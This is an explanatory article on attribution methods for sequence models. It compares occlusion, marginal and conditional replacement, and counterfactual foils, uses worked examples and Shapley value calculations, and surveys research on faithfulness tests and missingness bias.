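# Counterfactual versus occlusion perturbations when explaining predictions of sequence models

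## Explaining a prediction by removing part of the input

A sequence model is a machine-learning model whose input is an ordered series of items, such as the words of a text or the hourly readings of a hospital monitor. Most sequence models are now neural networks, and nobody can tell from a large network's parameters why it gave a particular output. A common way to find out is to change part of the input, run the model again, and count that part as important if the output changes a lot.

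The difficulty is deciding how to change part of the input. Occlusion deletes the part or replaces it with an uninformative filler. Counterfactual replacement substitutes another realistic value, such as a different word that could have appeared there. Both methods score every part of the input, but they often rank different parts as most important.

The input, its parts and the output to explain vary between models. A sentiment classifier takes a movie review, such as "The plot is dull but the acting is superb", and returns the probability that the review is positive. The parts are the words of the review. A hospital model takes an intensive-care record, such as 48 hourly rows of heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, and returns the patient's risk of dying. A part can be one reading or six hours of one signal. A large language model takes a prompt, such as "The capital of Australia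 is", and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The parts can be tokens, sentences or whole documents pasted in by a user, and the output to explain can be one token or a long answer.

### A score for each part

Attribution means scoring each part of an input by how much it contributed to one prediction. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) explains that the name comes from attributing a model's decision to its input features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. "Sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction, and "no fatigue" counts against it. A doctor can compare these scores with her own knowledge before relying on the model.

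Some attribution methods work from a network's gradients or attention weights and remove nothing. Methods that do remove something follow one recipe:

score of part i = f(x) − E[ f(x₋ᵢ, zᵢ) ]

Here x is the input, x₋ᵢ is the input without part i, and zᵢ is whatever fills the gap. The output of interest is f(x), for instance the probability of "positive". E is the average over all possible values of zᵢ, weighted by their probabilities. A rule that always uses the same filler needs only one extra run of the model. The score is positive if the part raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

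*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 published explanation methods fit a more general version of this recipe. Each method makes three choices: how to remove parts of the input, which output to measure, and how to summarize the results as a score. These choices can be combined freely, so two methods that differ in only one of them can still give different explanations. Occlusion and counterfactual replacement differ in how they remove parts of the input.

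### Why removal needs a replacement rule

Part of an input usually can't be removed by leaving it empty, because most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*). A network multiplies its inputs by weights, so every input position needs a value. The intensive-care model, for example, still needs a number for hour 17 when that hour is hidden.

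Zero is itself a value, even when it is used to stand for a missing feature. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If men are coded as 0, replacing a man's gender with zero changes nothing, and the feature scores 0. If men are coded as 1, the same replacement recodes him as a woman, and the feature scores −10. The two models make identical predictions for everyone, so the scores differ only because zero means "man" in the first and "woman" in the second.

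Many language networks accept sentences of any length, so a word can be deleted without a substitute. But the shorter sentence is a new input, in which later words have new positions and the grammar may be broken. Every removal method therefore needs a replacement rule, a procedure for choosing what stands in for the missing part. The table applies six rules to the word "superb" in the movie review.

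| Replacement rule | What the model receives | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The plot is dull but the acting is" | Occlusion |
| Mask token | All nine positions, with a special "hidden word" symbol in the last one | Occlusion |
| Zero embedding | All nine positions, with a row of zeros for the vector that normally represents "superb" | Occlusion |
| Attention masking | The original words, with a switch that stops the network from drawing on the last one | Occlusion |
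| Draw from a language model | "… the acting is good", "… is weak", "… is uneven", each as often as a language model predicts it | Counterfactual |
| Chosen foil | "… the acting is terrible" | Counterfactual |

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares every rule in the table except the chosen foil. Drawing the new word from a language model is an example of conditional replacement, because the word depends on the rest of the sentence. Marginal replacement ignores the rest and draws from the data as a whole, so it might produce "the acting is Tuesday". In the notation of Covert and colleagues, where S is the set of parts that stay, the conditional rule computes E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The marginal rule keeps x_S fixed and averages f over values of the other parts from the whole dataset. Each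 rule rests on its own assumption about the data, and each can produce an input unlike anything the model was trained on.

The replacement rule can change a word's score considerably, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the classifier gives the full review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and 0.40 when the mask token replaces the last word, "superb". Occlusion then gives "superb" a score of 0.50. Suppose instead that a language model proposes "good" half the time, "weak" 30% of the time and "uneven" 20% of the time, and the classifier's outputs for those sentences are 0.84, 0.10 and 0.20. The average output is 0.49, so the score is 0.41. With "terrible" as the foil, the output falls to 0.04 and the score is 0.86. All three scores are correct, but the last one measures only how much the prediction depends on the critic having written "superb" instead of "terrible", not how much it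 depends on the critic's choice of word in general.

In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko explained single predictions by comparing each with the average prediction over the other values a feature could take. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and monitored the classifier's output at each position to check whether the network had located the object or was relying on the background. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) extended this blanking to words and to the internal units of language networks.

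### Removing one part or many

Leave-one-out is the simplest way to score parts of an input by removing them. It removes one part, records the change in output, and restores that part before removing the next. Li and colleagues applied this to sentences from movie reviews, scoring each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word was removed. Words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" scored highest. Some scores were negative, meaning that the model gave the correct label a higher likelihood without the word. This happened with "skip" in the favourable review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", presumably because the word usually appears in unfavourable reviews.

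Leave-one-out can underrate parts of the input that duplicate each other. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", removing either one may barely change the output, so both words score near zero even though the prediction depends on the pair. LIME and Shapley values address this by removing parts in groups.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, works in four steps for text:

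1. Describe the input as a list of ones, one for each word present.
2. Make many copies with random subsets of the words switched off, and run the model on each copy.
3. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model, limited to a small number of words, that predicts the outputs from the ones and zeros.

The scores are the coefficients of the linear model. They describe the network's behaviour near this one input, but they can describe it poorly if that behaviour is far from linear even there.

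Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Chen and colleagues explain them with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To credit one employee, take every possible group of the others, note how much profit rises when she joins, and average the rises. For d parts, with v(S) as the model's output when only the parts in S are present, the score of part i is

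φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. The factorials weight each set so that every order in which the parts might arrive counts equally. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods whose scores add up, only this one has three properties they wanted. One is that the scores sum exactly to the gap between the actual output and a base value, the output expected with no part known. Another is that a part whose contribution grows never loses score. The cost is steep. The nine-word review has 512 subsets, and every extra word doubles the number, so practical methods sample.

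Computing v(S) still requires a rule for filling the places outside S. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) with conditional replacement but, because conditional averages are hard to compute, approximated it by treating the parts as independent, which amounts to marginal replacement. Two programs that compute "Shapley values" can therefore give different answers for the same model and input.

### What "counterfactual" means

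The word "counterfactual" has at least three uses in this literature. In the phrase "counterfactual replacement", it means a realistic value that the part of the input could have had but did not, such as a different adjective in a review or a normal blood pressure at hour 17.

Many researchers use "counterfactual explanation" in a different sense, to mean the smallest edit to an input that flips the model's prediction. This kind of explanation is a changed input, whereas an attribution is a list of scores. Li and colleagues came close to this when they used reinforcement learning to find the fewest words whose removal changes the model's decision. Because their method only deletes words, the resulting text may not be realistic.

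Hase and colleagues use "counterfactual" even more broadly, for any altered input that an explanation compares with the original, including a sentence full of mask tokens. This usage makes sense because asking what the model would have done without a word is counterfactual reasoning, whatever replaces the word. Covert and colleagues likewise describe all feature removal as "subtractive counterfactual reasoning". But the broad term covers both blanks and realistic alternatives, so results reported for "counterfactual inputs" may come only from occlusion.

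A foil, the specific alternative chosen for a comparison, can be in the input or the output. An input foil replaces part of x, as when "terrible" replaces "superb", while an output foil leaves x unchanged and changes the quantity f. For the prompt about Australia, an explanation could address the probability of "Canberra" alone, or the difference between the log-probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney". This choice can change how the prompt's words rank in importance. "Australia" makes both cities more likely, so it may matter a great deal for "Canberra" alone but much less for the difference, while "capital" distinguishes the two cities. An explanation can use both kinds of foil by swapping "Australia" for "France" and comparing "Canberra" with "Paris". LIME in its original form has no output foil, since Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately.

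### Faithfulness, plausibility and two tests

When two replacement rules give different scores, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give reasons not to choose the scores that look more sensible. They separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions that come with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve,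 even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

Conversely, an explanation can look absurd and still be informative. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy. The highest-scoring words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with religion. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the data, which an explanation tuned to look reasonable would have hidden. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reports a similar tension across explanation types, between one measure of faithfulness and agreement with the words that human annotators marked.

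Researchers can't observe a network's reasoning directly, so they test explanations of it indirectly. In the deletion test, they rank the parts of the input by score and remove the highest-scored parts first. The ranking is better if the prediction falls faster. Samek and colleagues developed a version for images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). They also test the reverse order, removing the lowest-scored regions first, in which case the prediction should hold steady for as long as possible.

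Arras, Horn and colleagues applied the test to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016). They took newsgroup posts that a network had classified correctly by topic, set word vectors to zero from most to least relevant, and tracked accuracy. Accuracy fell fastest with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network's layers. It fell more slowly with gradient scores, and most slowly when words were removed in random order. They then took posts that the network had misclassified and deleted the lowest-scored words first. Accuracy rose with layer-wise relevance propagation, which is good evidence that the words it scored negatively had misled the network.

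Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are two common measures based on removing part of the input. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence drops when the top-scored parts are removed, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is how much it drops when only those parts remain, and a small drop is good. Hase and colleagues average each measure over several fractions of the text, from 5% to 50%.

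All of these tests remove something, so they need their own replacement rule, and a prediction might fall because the filler is unusual rather than because information was lost. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduces ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to separate these two causes. ROAR replaces the top-scored pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The new network has seen the filler throughout training, so the filler should no longer be an unusual input.

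On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the original network reached 76.68% accuracy on intact images but only 0.5% when a random 90% of each image was replaced. Networks retrained on images altered in this way averaged 63.53%. The altered images therefore still held enough information for a fairly accurate classifier, and most of the original network's drop came from the unfamiliar input. ROAR controls for this effect, but it does so by judging an explanation of one network by the accuracy of another.

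## What each replacement assumes about the data

Replacement rules differ in how they compute v(S), the model's output when only the parts in S are present. Let R be the parts to remove and X a random example from the data. Most methods use one of four formulas:

Fixed baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Foil: v(S) = f(x_S, c_R)

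The fixed baseline b is a single reference input, such as a row of zeros, a string of mask tokens or the average example. Scores based on it explain the difference between f(x) and f(b). They measure the effect of removing part of the input only if the model treats b as missing input, which all occlusion methods assume. Chen and colleagues doubt that a neutral baseline always exists. The average of a yes-or-no feature can be 0.5, a value no example has. A pixel that happens to match the baseline colour gets a score of zero, however much the network relies on it.

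A foil c enters the formula in the same place, but it doesn't have to be assumed neutral. The score describes the effect of having the original word instead of c, and it holds only for that c. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that every attribution needs some such comparison, because asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only once someone has specified what the input should have been instead.

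Marginal replacement averages over many foils, taken from random examples in the data. The score measures how the output changes, on average, when we fix the parts in S by hand and let the others vary as they do across the whole dataset. The parts in R usually come from one example, so they fit each other, but they may not fit those in S. Marginal replacement therefore assumes that the model's output for such mixtures is meaningful.

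Conditional replacement fills in the hidden parts of an input only with values that fit the visible parts, S. v(S) is the best guess at the model's output from S alone, and a part's score is how much seeing that part changes the guess. This method requires knowing how the parts of the data depend on each other, which nobody knows exactly for language or hospital records.

Some papers call marginal replacement "interventional", "random baseline" or "off-manifold", and conditional replacement "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region where realistic inputs lie. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a different scheme, which draws the missing values from a causal model of the data.

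### A model that reads one word of two

A small model shows how much the rules can disagree. Each input has two words, each equally likely to be A or B, and the two words match in 90% of inputs. The model reads only word 1 and outputs 1 for A and 0 for B. The input to explain is (A, A), for which the output is 1.

Leave-one-out needs only two runs of this model, f(A, A) = 1 and f(B, A) = 0, so the score of word 1 is the probability that the rule replaces that word with B.

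| Replacement for word 1 | Chance of A | Chance of B | Average output | Score of word 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foil B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conditional on word 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mask token | – | – | m | 1 − m |

Word 2 scores 0 in every row, because the model never reads it.

The conditional score of word 1 is only 0.1, although the whole output depends on that word. Word 2 nearly determines word 1, so the replacement is usually another A. If the words always matched, word 1 would score 0. Conditional replacement gives low scores to parts that are predictable from their context, even when the model relies on them. Such parts are common in sequences. For example, the context all but determines the third word of "United States of America", and the heart rate at hour 17 is usually close to the values at hours 16 and 18.

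Marginal replacement avoids this by drawing the replacement without regard to word 2, but it produces the pair (B, A) half the time, whereas mismatched pairs make up only 10% of the data. This is harmless here because the model's output doesn't depend on word 2, but a real network may respond strangely to combinations it has rarely or never seen. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example of such a combination for census data, a person whose marital status is "never married" and whose relationship is "husband".

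The mask's score depends entirely on m, the model's output when a mask token replaces word 1. If the model never saw a mask in training, training did not determine m. It could be 0, which gives the foil's score, 0.5, which gives the marginal score, or 1, which gives a score of 0 to the only word that matters. The next section covers measurements of how real networks respond to masks. If the model were trained with masks, its most accurate output for a masked word followed by A would be 0.9, and the mask would then give the conditional score. Chen and colleagues list training with missing features among the ways to estimate conditional averages, though it produces a different model from the one that ignores word 2.

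Shapley values also require the output when both words are missing and when only word 2 is present.

| Words present | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Word 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Word 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two words there are two orders of arrival, and each word's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two. For marginal replacement:

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

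φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

For conditional replacement:

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.3

φ₂ = ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the gap between the output and its average. But conditional replacement gives 40% of the credit to a word the model does not use.

A formula in Enouen and Liu (2025), *INSTASHAP*, shows where that credit comes from. Seeing only word 1 raises the expected output by 0.5, and seeing only word 2 raises it by 0.4. Seeing both raises it by only 0.5, so the two effects overlap by 0.4. Shapley values split the overlap equally, subtracting 0.2 from each effect, which leaves scores of 0.3 and 0.2. The overlap cannot be detected from the scores alone. A different model that adds 0.6 when word 1 is A and 0.4 when word 2 is A gets exactly the same scores on data where the words are independent, and that model does use both words.

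Leave-one-out never gives credit to a part of the input that the model does not use, even with conditional replacement, because everything the model uses stays in place. An unused part gets credit only when a method removes several parts at once and uses that part to help predict the others. Conditional replacement gives low scores to predictable parts under both leave-one-out and Shapley values.

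### Setting a value or observing it

The dispute between marginal and conditional replacement is about whether the values filled in for the removed parts should depend on the parts that remain. In a hospital record, a high heart rate makes a fever more likely, so someone who sees the heart rate should revise their guess about the temperature. But typing a high heart rate into the model's input does not change the temperature field.

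Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation of a model concerns the typing. They separate a patient's real features from the numbers that enter the program. Whatever causes what inside the patient, the numbers alone cause the program's output. In Judea Pearl's notation for causal inference, do(X_S = x_S) means setting values by hand, and

E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

where Y is the program's output. The right-hand side is marginal replacement. Their main example is the two-word model with words that always match, for which conditional Shapley values are 0.25 for each word. They concluded that Lundberg and Lee had chosen the wrong definition of v(S) and then, by approximating it, computed the right quantity. On this view, estimating the conditional average more accurately makes explanations worse.

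In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found the same problem on real data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used three of the ten available measurements, but conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven as well. An auditor who had banned a feature could wrongly conclude that the model was still using it.

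This result is consistent with the theorem that justifies Shapley values. One of the theorem's conditions is that a player who adds nothing receives nothing, but that condition applies to v, not to f. Under conditional replacement, adding word 2 raises v from 0.5 to 0.9. The theorem holds for every definition of v(S), so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional replacement in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, partly with an example about auditing. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. The marginal Shapley value of sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional values of the two networks remained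 similar. This can happen because other features, such as being a "husband", reveal a person's sex. An auditor who relied on marginal values would therefore clear a model that treats men and women almost exactly as the original did.

If the words in the two-word example always match, a program that reads word 1 and a program that reads word 2 give the same output on all the data. Conditional Shapley values are (0.25, 0.25) for both programs, while marginal values are (0.5, 0) for the first and (0, 0.5) for the second. Frye and colleagues consider this difference in marginal values misleading, because it reflects only how the function is written. That seems right for auditing the model's past decisions but wrong for debugging, because the two programs will give different outputs when the words don't match.

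Their other main argument is that marginal replacement tests a model on inputs where its behavior may be erratic. They generated 10,000 examples with 20 features each. In 99% of the examples, every feature was a noisy reading of one hidden bit. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite bit. They trained an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, which classified every example correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give those five features the five highest scores. Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. Marginal replacement had mixed features from examples with different hidden bits, which created new outliers that the detector responded to.

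This is good evidence that impossible combinations can corrupt an explanation. It also makes conditional replacement look a little better than it should, because Frye and colleagues wrote the data-generating process and could sample from the exact conditional distribution.

In another experiment, they trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained 1,024 forests, one for each subset of the ten drugs, and measured how much accuracy each drug added. The gains agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest. So if a model is accurate enough, conditional scores measure how well each part of the input predicts the true answer. This is useful for studying drug use, but less useful for understanding how this particular forest works.

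In their survey, Chen and colleagues recount an example from their group's earlier paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), of a model that predicted mortality without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still ranked body mass index highly, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for finding which inputs a model's formula depends on, and conditional values for finding which information its predictions depend on.

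The field has not settled on either marginal or conditional replacement. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal ones mislead when features depend strongly on each other. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional definition as standard. Yet KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own method, uses marginal replacement.

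If the goal is faithfulness, the score of 0.2 for a word the model does not use is an error, which in principle favours marginal replacement. The case is weak for text, because a word drawn without regard to its sentence usually makes nonsense, and the score then depends on how the model responds to nonsense. Leave-one-out with conditional replacement is a reasonable compromise for sequences. It keeps the input plausible and gives an unused word a score of exactly zero, but it underrates words that the context predicts.

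Frye, Rowat and Feige divide shared credit another way, using knowledge about cause and effect. They average only over orders in which known causes arrive before their effects, rather than over every order. In the two-word example, if word 1 determines word 2 and so always arrives first, the conditional scores become 0.5 and 0. If word 2 always arrives first, they become 0.1 and 0.4. On the census data, sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value, but it had the largest score of any feature once it had to arrive before marital status, occupation and working hours. The method suits time series because they have a natural order, but the scores then depend on the causal assumption as well as on the model.

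### Estimating what fits the rest of the input

Marginal replacement is easy to compute because any sample of real examples can supply the values. Conditional replacement needs examples that agree with S, which quickly become scarce. Chen and colleagues point out that hardly anyone in a dataset will be exactly 5.879 feet tall, so an average over people of that height may include only the person whose prediction is being explained.

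Sundararajan and Najmi showed that in the extreme case, where every value in an input is unique in the data, every part gets the same score regardless of the model. The first part added is enough to identify the whole example, so it gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders divides that credit equally. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would make all ten measurements score the same. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but the scores changed when Sundararajan and Najmi widened the permitted distance from 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and they saw no clear way to choose the distance.

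Chen and colleagues consider it more promising to train either a generative model that fills in the missing parts or a surrogate, a second network that predicts the first network's output from incomplete inputs. Both can make errors that are hard to detect, because the true conditional averages are unknown outside artificial examples.

### Interventions that stay on realistic inputs

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, tried to keep the advantages of both rules. Their method, ManifoldShap, sets values by hand as marginal replacement does but discards any resulting input outside a chosen region Z:

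v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

Z is meant to contain the realistic inputs. To identify them, one can train a classifier to distinguish real examples from scrambled ones, or use a density estimate to find the regions where data are common. The model's behaviour outside Z then has no effect on the scores.

They tested this on 500 inputs with two strongly correlated features (correlation 0.85) and a function that used only the first. Conditional Shapley values ranked the unused feature higher for more than 30% of inputs, ManifoldShap for 4%, and unrestricted interventional values for none. They then changed the function to use the second feature too, but only in regions that contain about 0.1% of the data. The unrestricted values now ranked the second feature higher for more than 50% of inputs, and ManifoldShap for only about 10%.

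A second experiment used records of 6,172 criminal defendants. The classifier used only race for realistic inputs and only two invented columns, both correlated with race, for unrealistic ones. Marginal and conditional Shapley values both ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an invented column first. The test favoured ManifoldShap because the same region Z determined both where the classifier changed its behaviour and which inputs the explanation could use. Taufiq and colleagues also measured error as distance from the interventional scores of the unaltered function, a measure that someone who favours conditional Shapley values would reject.

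The scores depend heavily on the choice of Z. In the two-word example, a Z that contains every pair gives the marginal scores, 0.5 and 0. If Z contains only the matching pairs (A, A) and (B, B), fixing word 2 also determines word 1, and the scores become 0.25 and 0.25. These are further from what the model does than the conditional scores, 0.3 and 0.2. Taufiq and colleagues proved that an unread part is certain to score zero if Z restricts each part separately, but the purpose of Z is to rule out combinations of parts. They acknowledge that the method loses accuracy when realistic inputs are a small fraction of all possible inputs, as is usual for text.

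The choice of rule also affects the people who use the scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value on five tabular datasets. One kind drew missing values only from examples with a chosen model output. In the two-word example, if the chosen output were 0, this rule would always replace word 1 with B, the same as the foil.

No kind of value was best on every automatic measure. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, none reliably improved the accuracy of decisions. Compared with no explanation, conditional values multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.6. Reviewers were most likely to find explanations clear when the rule drew each missing feature independently, even though that produces less realistic inputs than ordinary marginal replacement. A clear explanation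 is not necessarily accurate. The data were tables with at most 54 features, so the results may not carry over to sequences.

### Choosing a background for an RNA model

Models of DNA and RNA make the choice of distribution unusually visible. RNA is a chain of four chemical letters (A, C, G and U), and many proteins attach to it where they find a particular short pattern, or motif. Removing a motif from one sequence shows what it contributed there. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, wanted to know what it contributes in general, so they inserted it into many background sequences instead:

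importance = E[ f(x with the motif) ] − E[ f(x) ]

They estimated this by running the network on 1,000 background sequences with and without the motif, and averaging the differences. In the notation above, this is marginal replacement with only the motif in S, and the score is v(S) minus the output when nothing is fixed. The background determines what "nothing fixed" means. Koo and colleagues tried seven:

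| Background | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| Letters drawn from a profile of the data | How common each letter is at each position |
| Real sequences, shuffled | How often each letter occurs |
| Real sequences, shuffled in a way that keeps neighbouring pairs | How often each pair of adjacent letters occurs |
| Real sequences from each quarter of the data, ranked by measured binding (four backgrounds) | Everything, including any motifs already present |

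The network predicted how strongly a protein binds to an RNA sequence of about 40 letters. For the protein RBFOX1, the six-letter string with the highest importance was UGCAUG, the motif that laboratory experiments had already identified. Changing one letter of the motif altered its importance roughly in line with physical measurements of binding strength. In all seven backgrounds, inserting two or three copies raised the prediction by about two or three times as much as inserting one.

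Koo and colleagues think this agreement may be due to the dataset. Its designers included every possible nine-letter string at least 16 times, so the sequences were very diverse and almost any random background resembled them. When letters hardly depend on each other, marginal and conditional replacement are nearly the same, so their results differ little.

The background mattered when a motif's effect depended on its surroundings. The protein VTS1 binds its motif more strongly in the loop of a hairpin, which forms when two stretches of the same RNA strand pair up. Koo and colleagues built background sequences that fold into hairpins and inserted the motif in either the loop or the paired stem. The network predicted stronger binding when the motif was in the loop than when it was in the stem or at the same positions in random RNA. Averaging over random backgrounds alone would not have shown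 that the network had learned this preference.

For other datasets, they advise repeating the analysis with several backgrounds. If a classifier separates DNA that binds a protein from DNA that does not, they suggest inserting motifs into the non-binding sequences, which are real examples from the classifier's training data.

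## Occlusion and how models respond to blanks

A network's training determines whether it treats a mask token or a row of zeros as missing information, and that training may never have included either.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding and combines it with information about the token's position. The results then pass through layers in which each position draws on information from others, a process called attention. Occlusion can interfere at any of these steps. The table shows what happens when each rule removes "dull" from "The plot is dull but the acting is superb".

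| Rule | What the model receives | Length and positions | What training covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The plot is but the acting is superb" | One word shorter; the last five words each move forward one place | Texts of this length, but rarely with this grammar |
| Mask or unknown token | A special symbol in place of "dull" | Unchanged | Depends on the model |
| Zero embedding | A row of zeros in place of the embedding of "dull" | Unchanged | Nothing similar |
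| Attention masking | All nine words, but the others cannot draw on "dull" | Unchanged, with a gap in fourth place | Gaps at the end of a text, but rarely in the middle |

Attention masking uses a mechanism that transformers already have. Texts processed in a batch must be the same length, so programs pad the shorter ones and turn off attention to the padding. Zero embeddings don't occur in ordinary input, because no word has an embedding of zeros. Setting a network's internal activations to zero may likewise produce a state that doesn't occur in ordinary use.

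Mask tokens are harder to judge. BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used text models, saw many mask tokens in their first stage of training, when they learned to predict hidden words. A second stage, fine-tuning, turns them into classifiers using labelled texts that normally contain no masks. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that the first stage usually masks only 12% or 15% of tokens, while deletion tests mask up to 100%. They also think the model is likely to forget the mask token during fine-tuning. An unknown token, which stands for words outside a model's vocabulary, can mislead the model even if it is familiar, because in training it marked a rare word rather than a missing one.

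### Missingness bias

Blanks can push a model's predictions in a consistent direction. The clearest evidence comes from images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and showed them to ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides filters across the whole picture and cannot skip a region. For a picture of a flatworm, the model predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. Over many photographs, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, most of its predictions were unrelated to the original subject. Jain and colleagues named this effect missingness bias.

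They also tested a vision transformer, which reads a picture as a set of patches, each labelled with its position. When they left patches out altogether, the model usually kept its original answer or gave a related one. The remaining patches keep their position labels, so this is closer to attention masking than to deleting words. The transformer design alone doesn't prevent the bias. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out irrelevant patches of a brain scan, and a vision transformer changed its diagnosis from "tumor" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible.

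The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight filler colours and compared the top-scored regions for each pair of colours. The regions overlapped barely more than random ones would. In a deletion test, removing LIME's top regions changed ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as removing random regions. In the same test on the vision transformer, with patches left out, removing the regions LIME scored highest for that model changed predictions clearly faster than removing random ones.

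Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias with a formula that they credit to Jain and colleagues, among others:

missingness bias = D_KL(P′ ‖ P) = Σₖ P′ₖ log(P′ₖ / Pₖ)

Pₖ is the share of intact inputs for which the model predicts class k, and P′ₖ is the share when random parts of the inputs are missing. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more. If a sentiment classifier calls 50% of intact reviews positive and 60% of masked reviews positive, the bias is 0.02, using natural logarithms. The bias rises to 0.19 if it calls 80% of masked reviews positive.

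A low bias does not guarantee sensible predictions. If masking made this classifier swap every "positive" for "negative" and vice versa, each label's share would stay at 50% and the bias would be zero. A high bias is also not always a fault. If 60% of reviews are positive and every word is hidden, the best guess for each review is "positive", and a model that always guessed this would have a bias of 0.51.

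### Scores that depend on the random seed

Hooker and colleagues objected that an unfamiliar filler makes it unclear why a prediction fell. Hase and colleagues do not find this objection strong enough. They argue that there is no ambiguity for a particular trained model, because inserting the filler changed its output, and that a model used to the filler would be a different model.

Hase and colleagues argue that people who read that a word was important expect this to reflect what the model learned from data. But training does not determine the output for an unfamiliar input. That output depends partly on the model's prior (the assumptions built into its design and training settings) and partly on the random seed, which fixes its starting weights and the order of its training examples. They call an explanation based on such outputs "socially misaligned" because it conveys something other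 than what people take it to mean.

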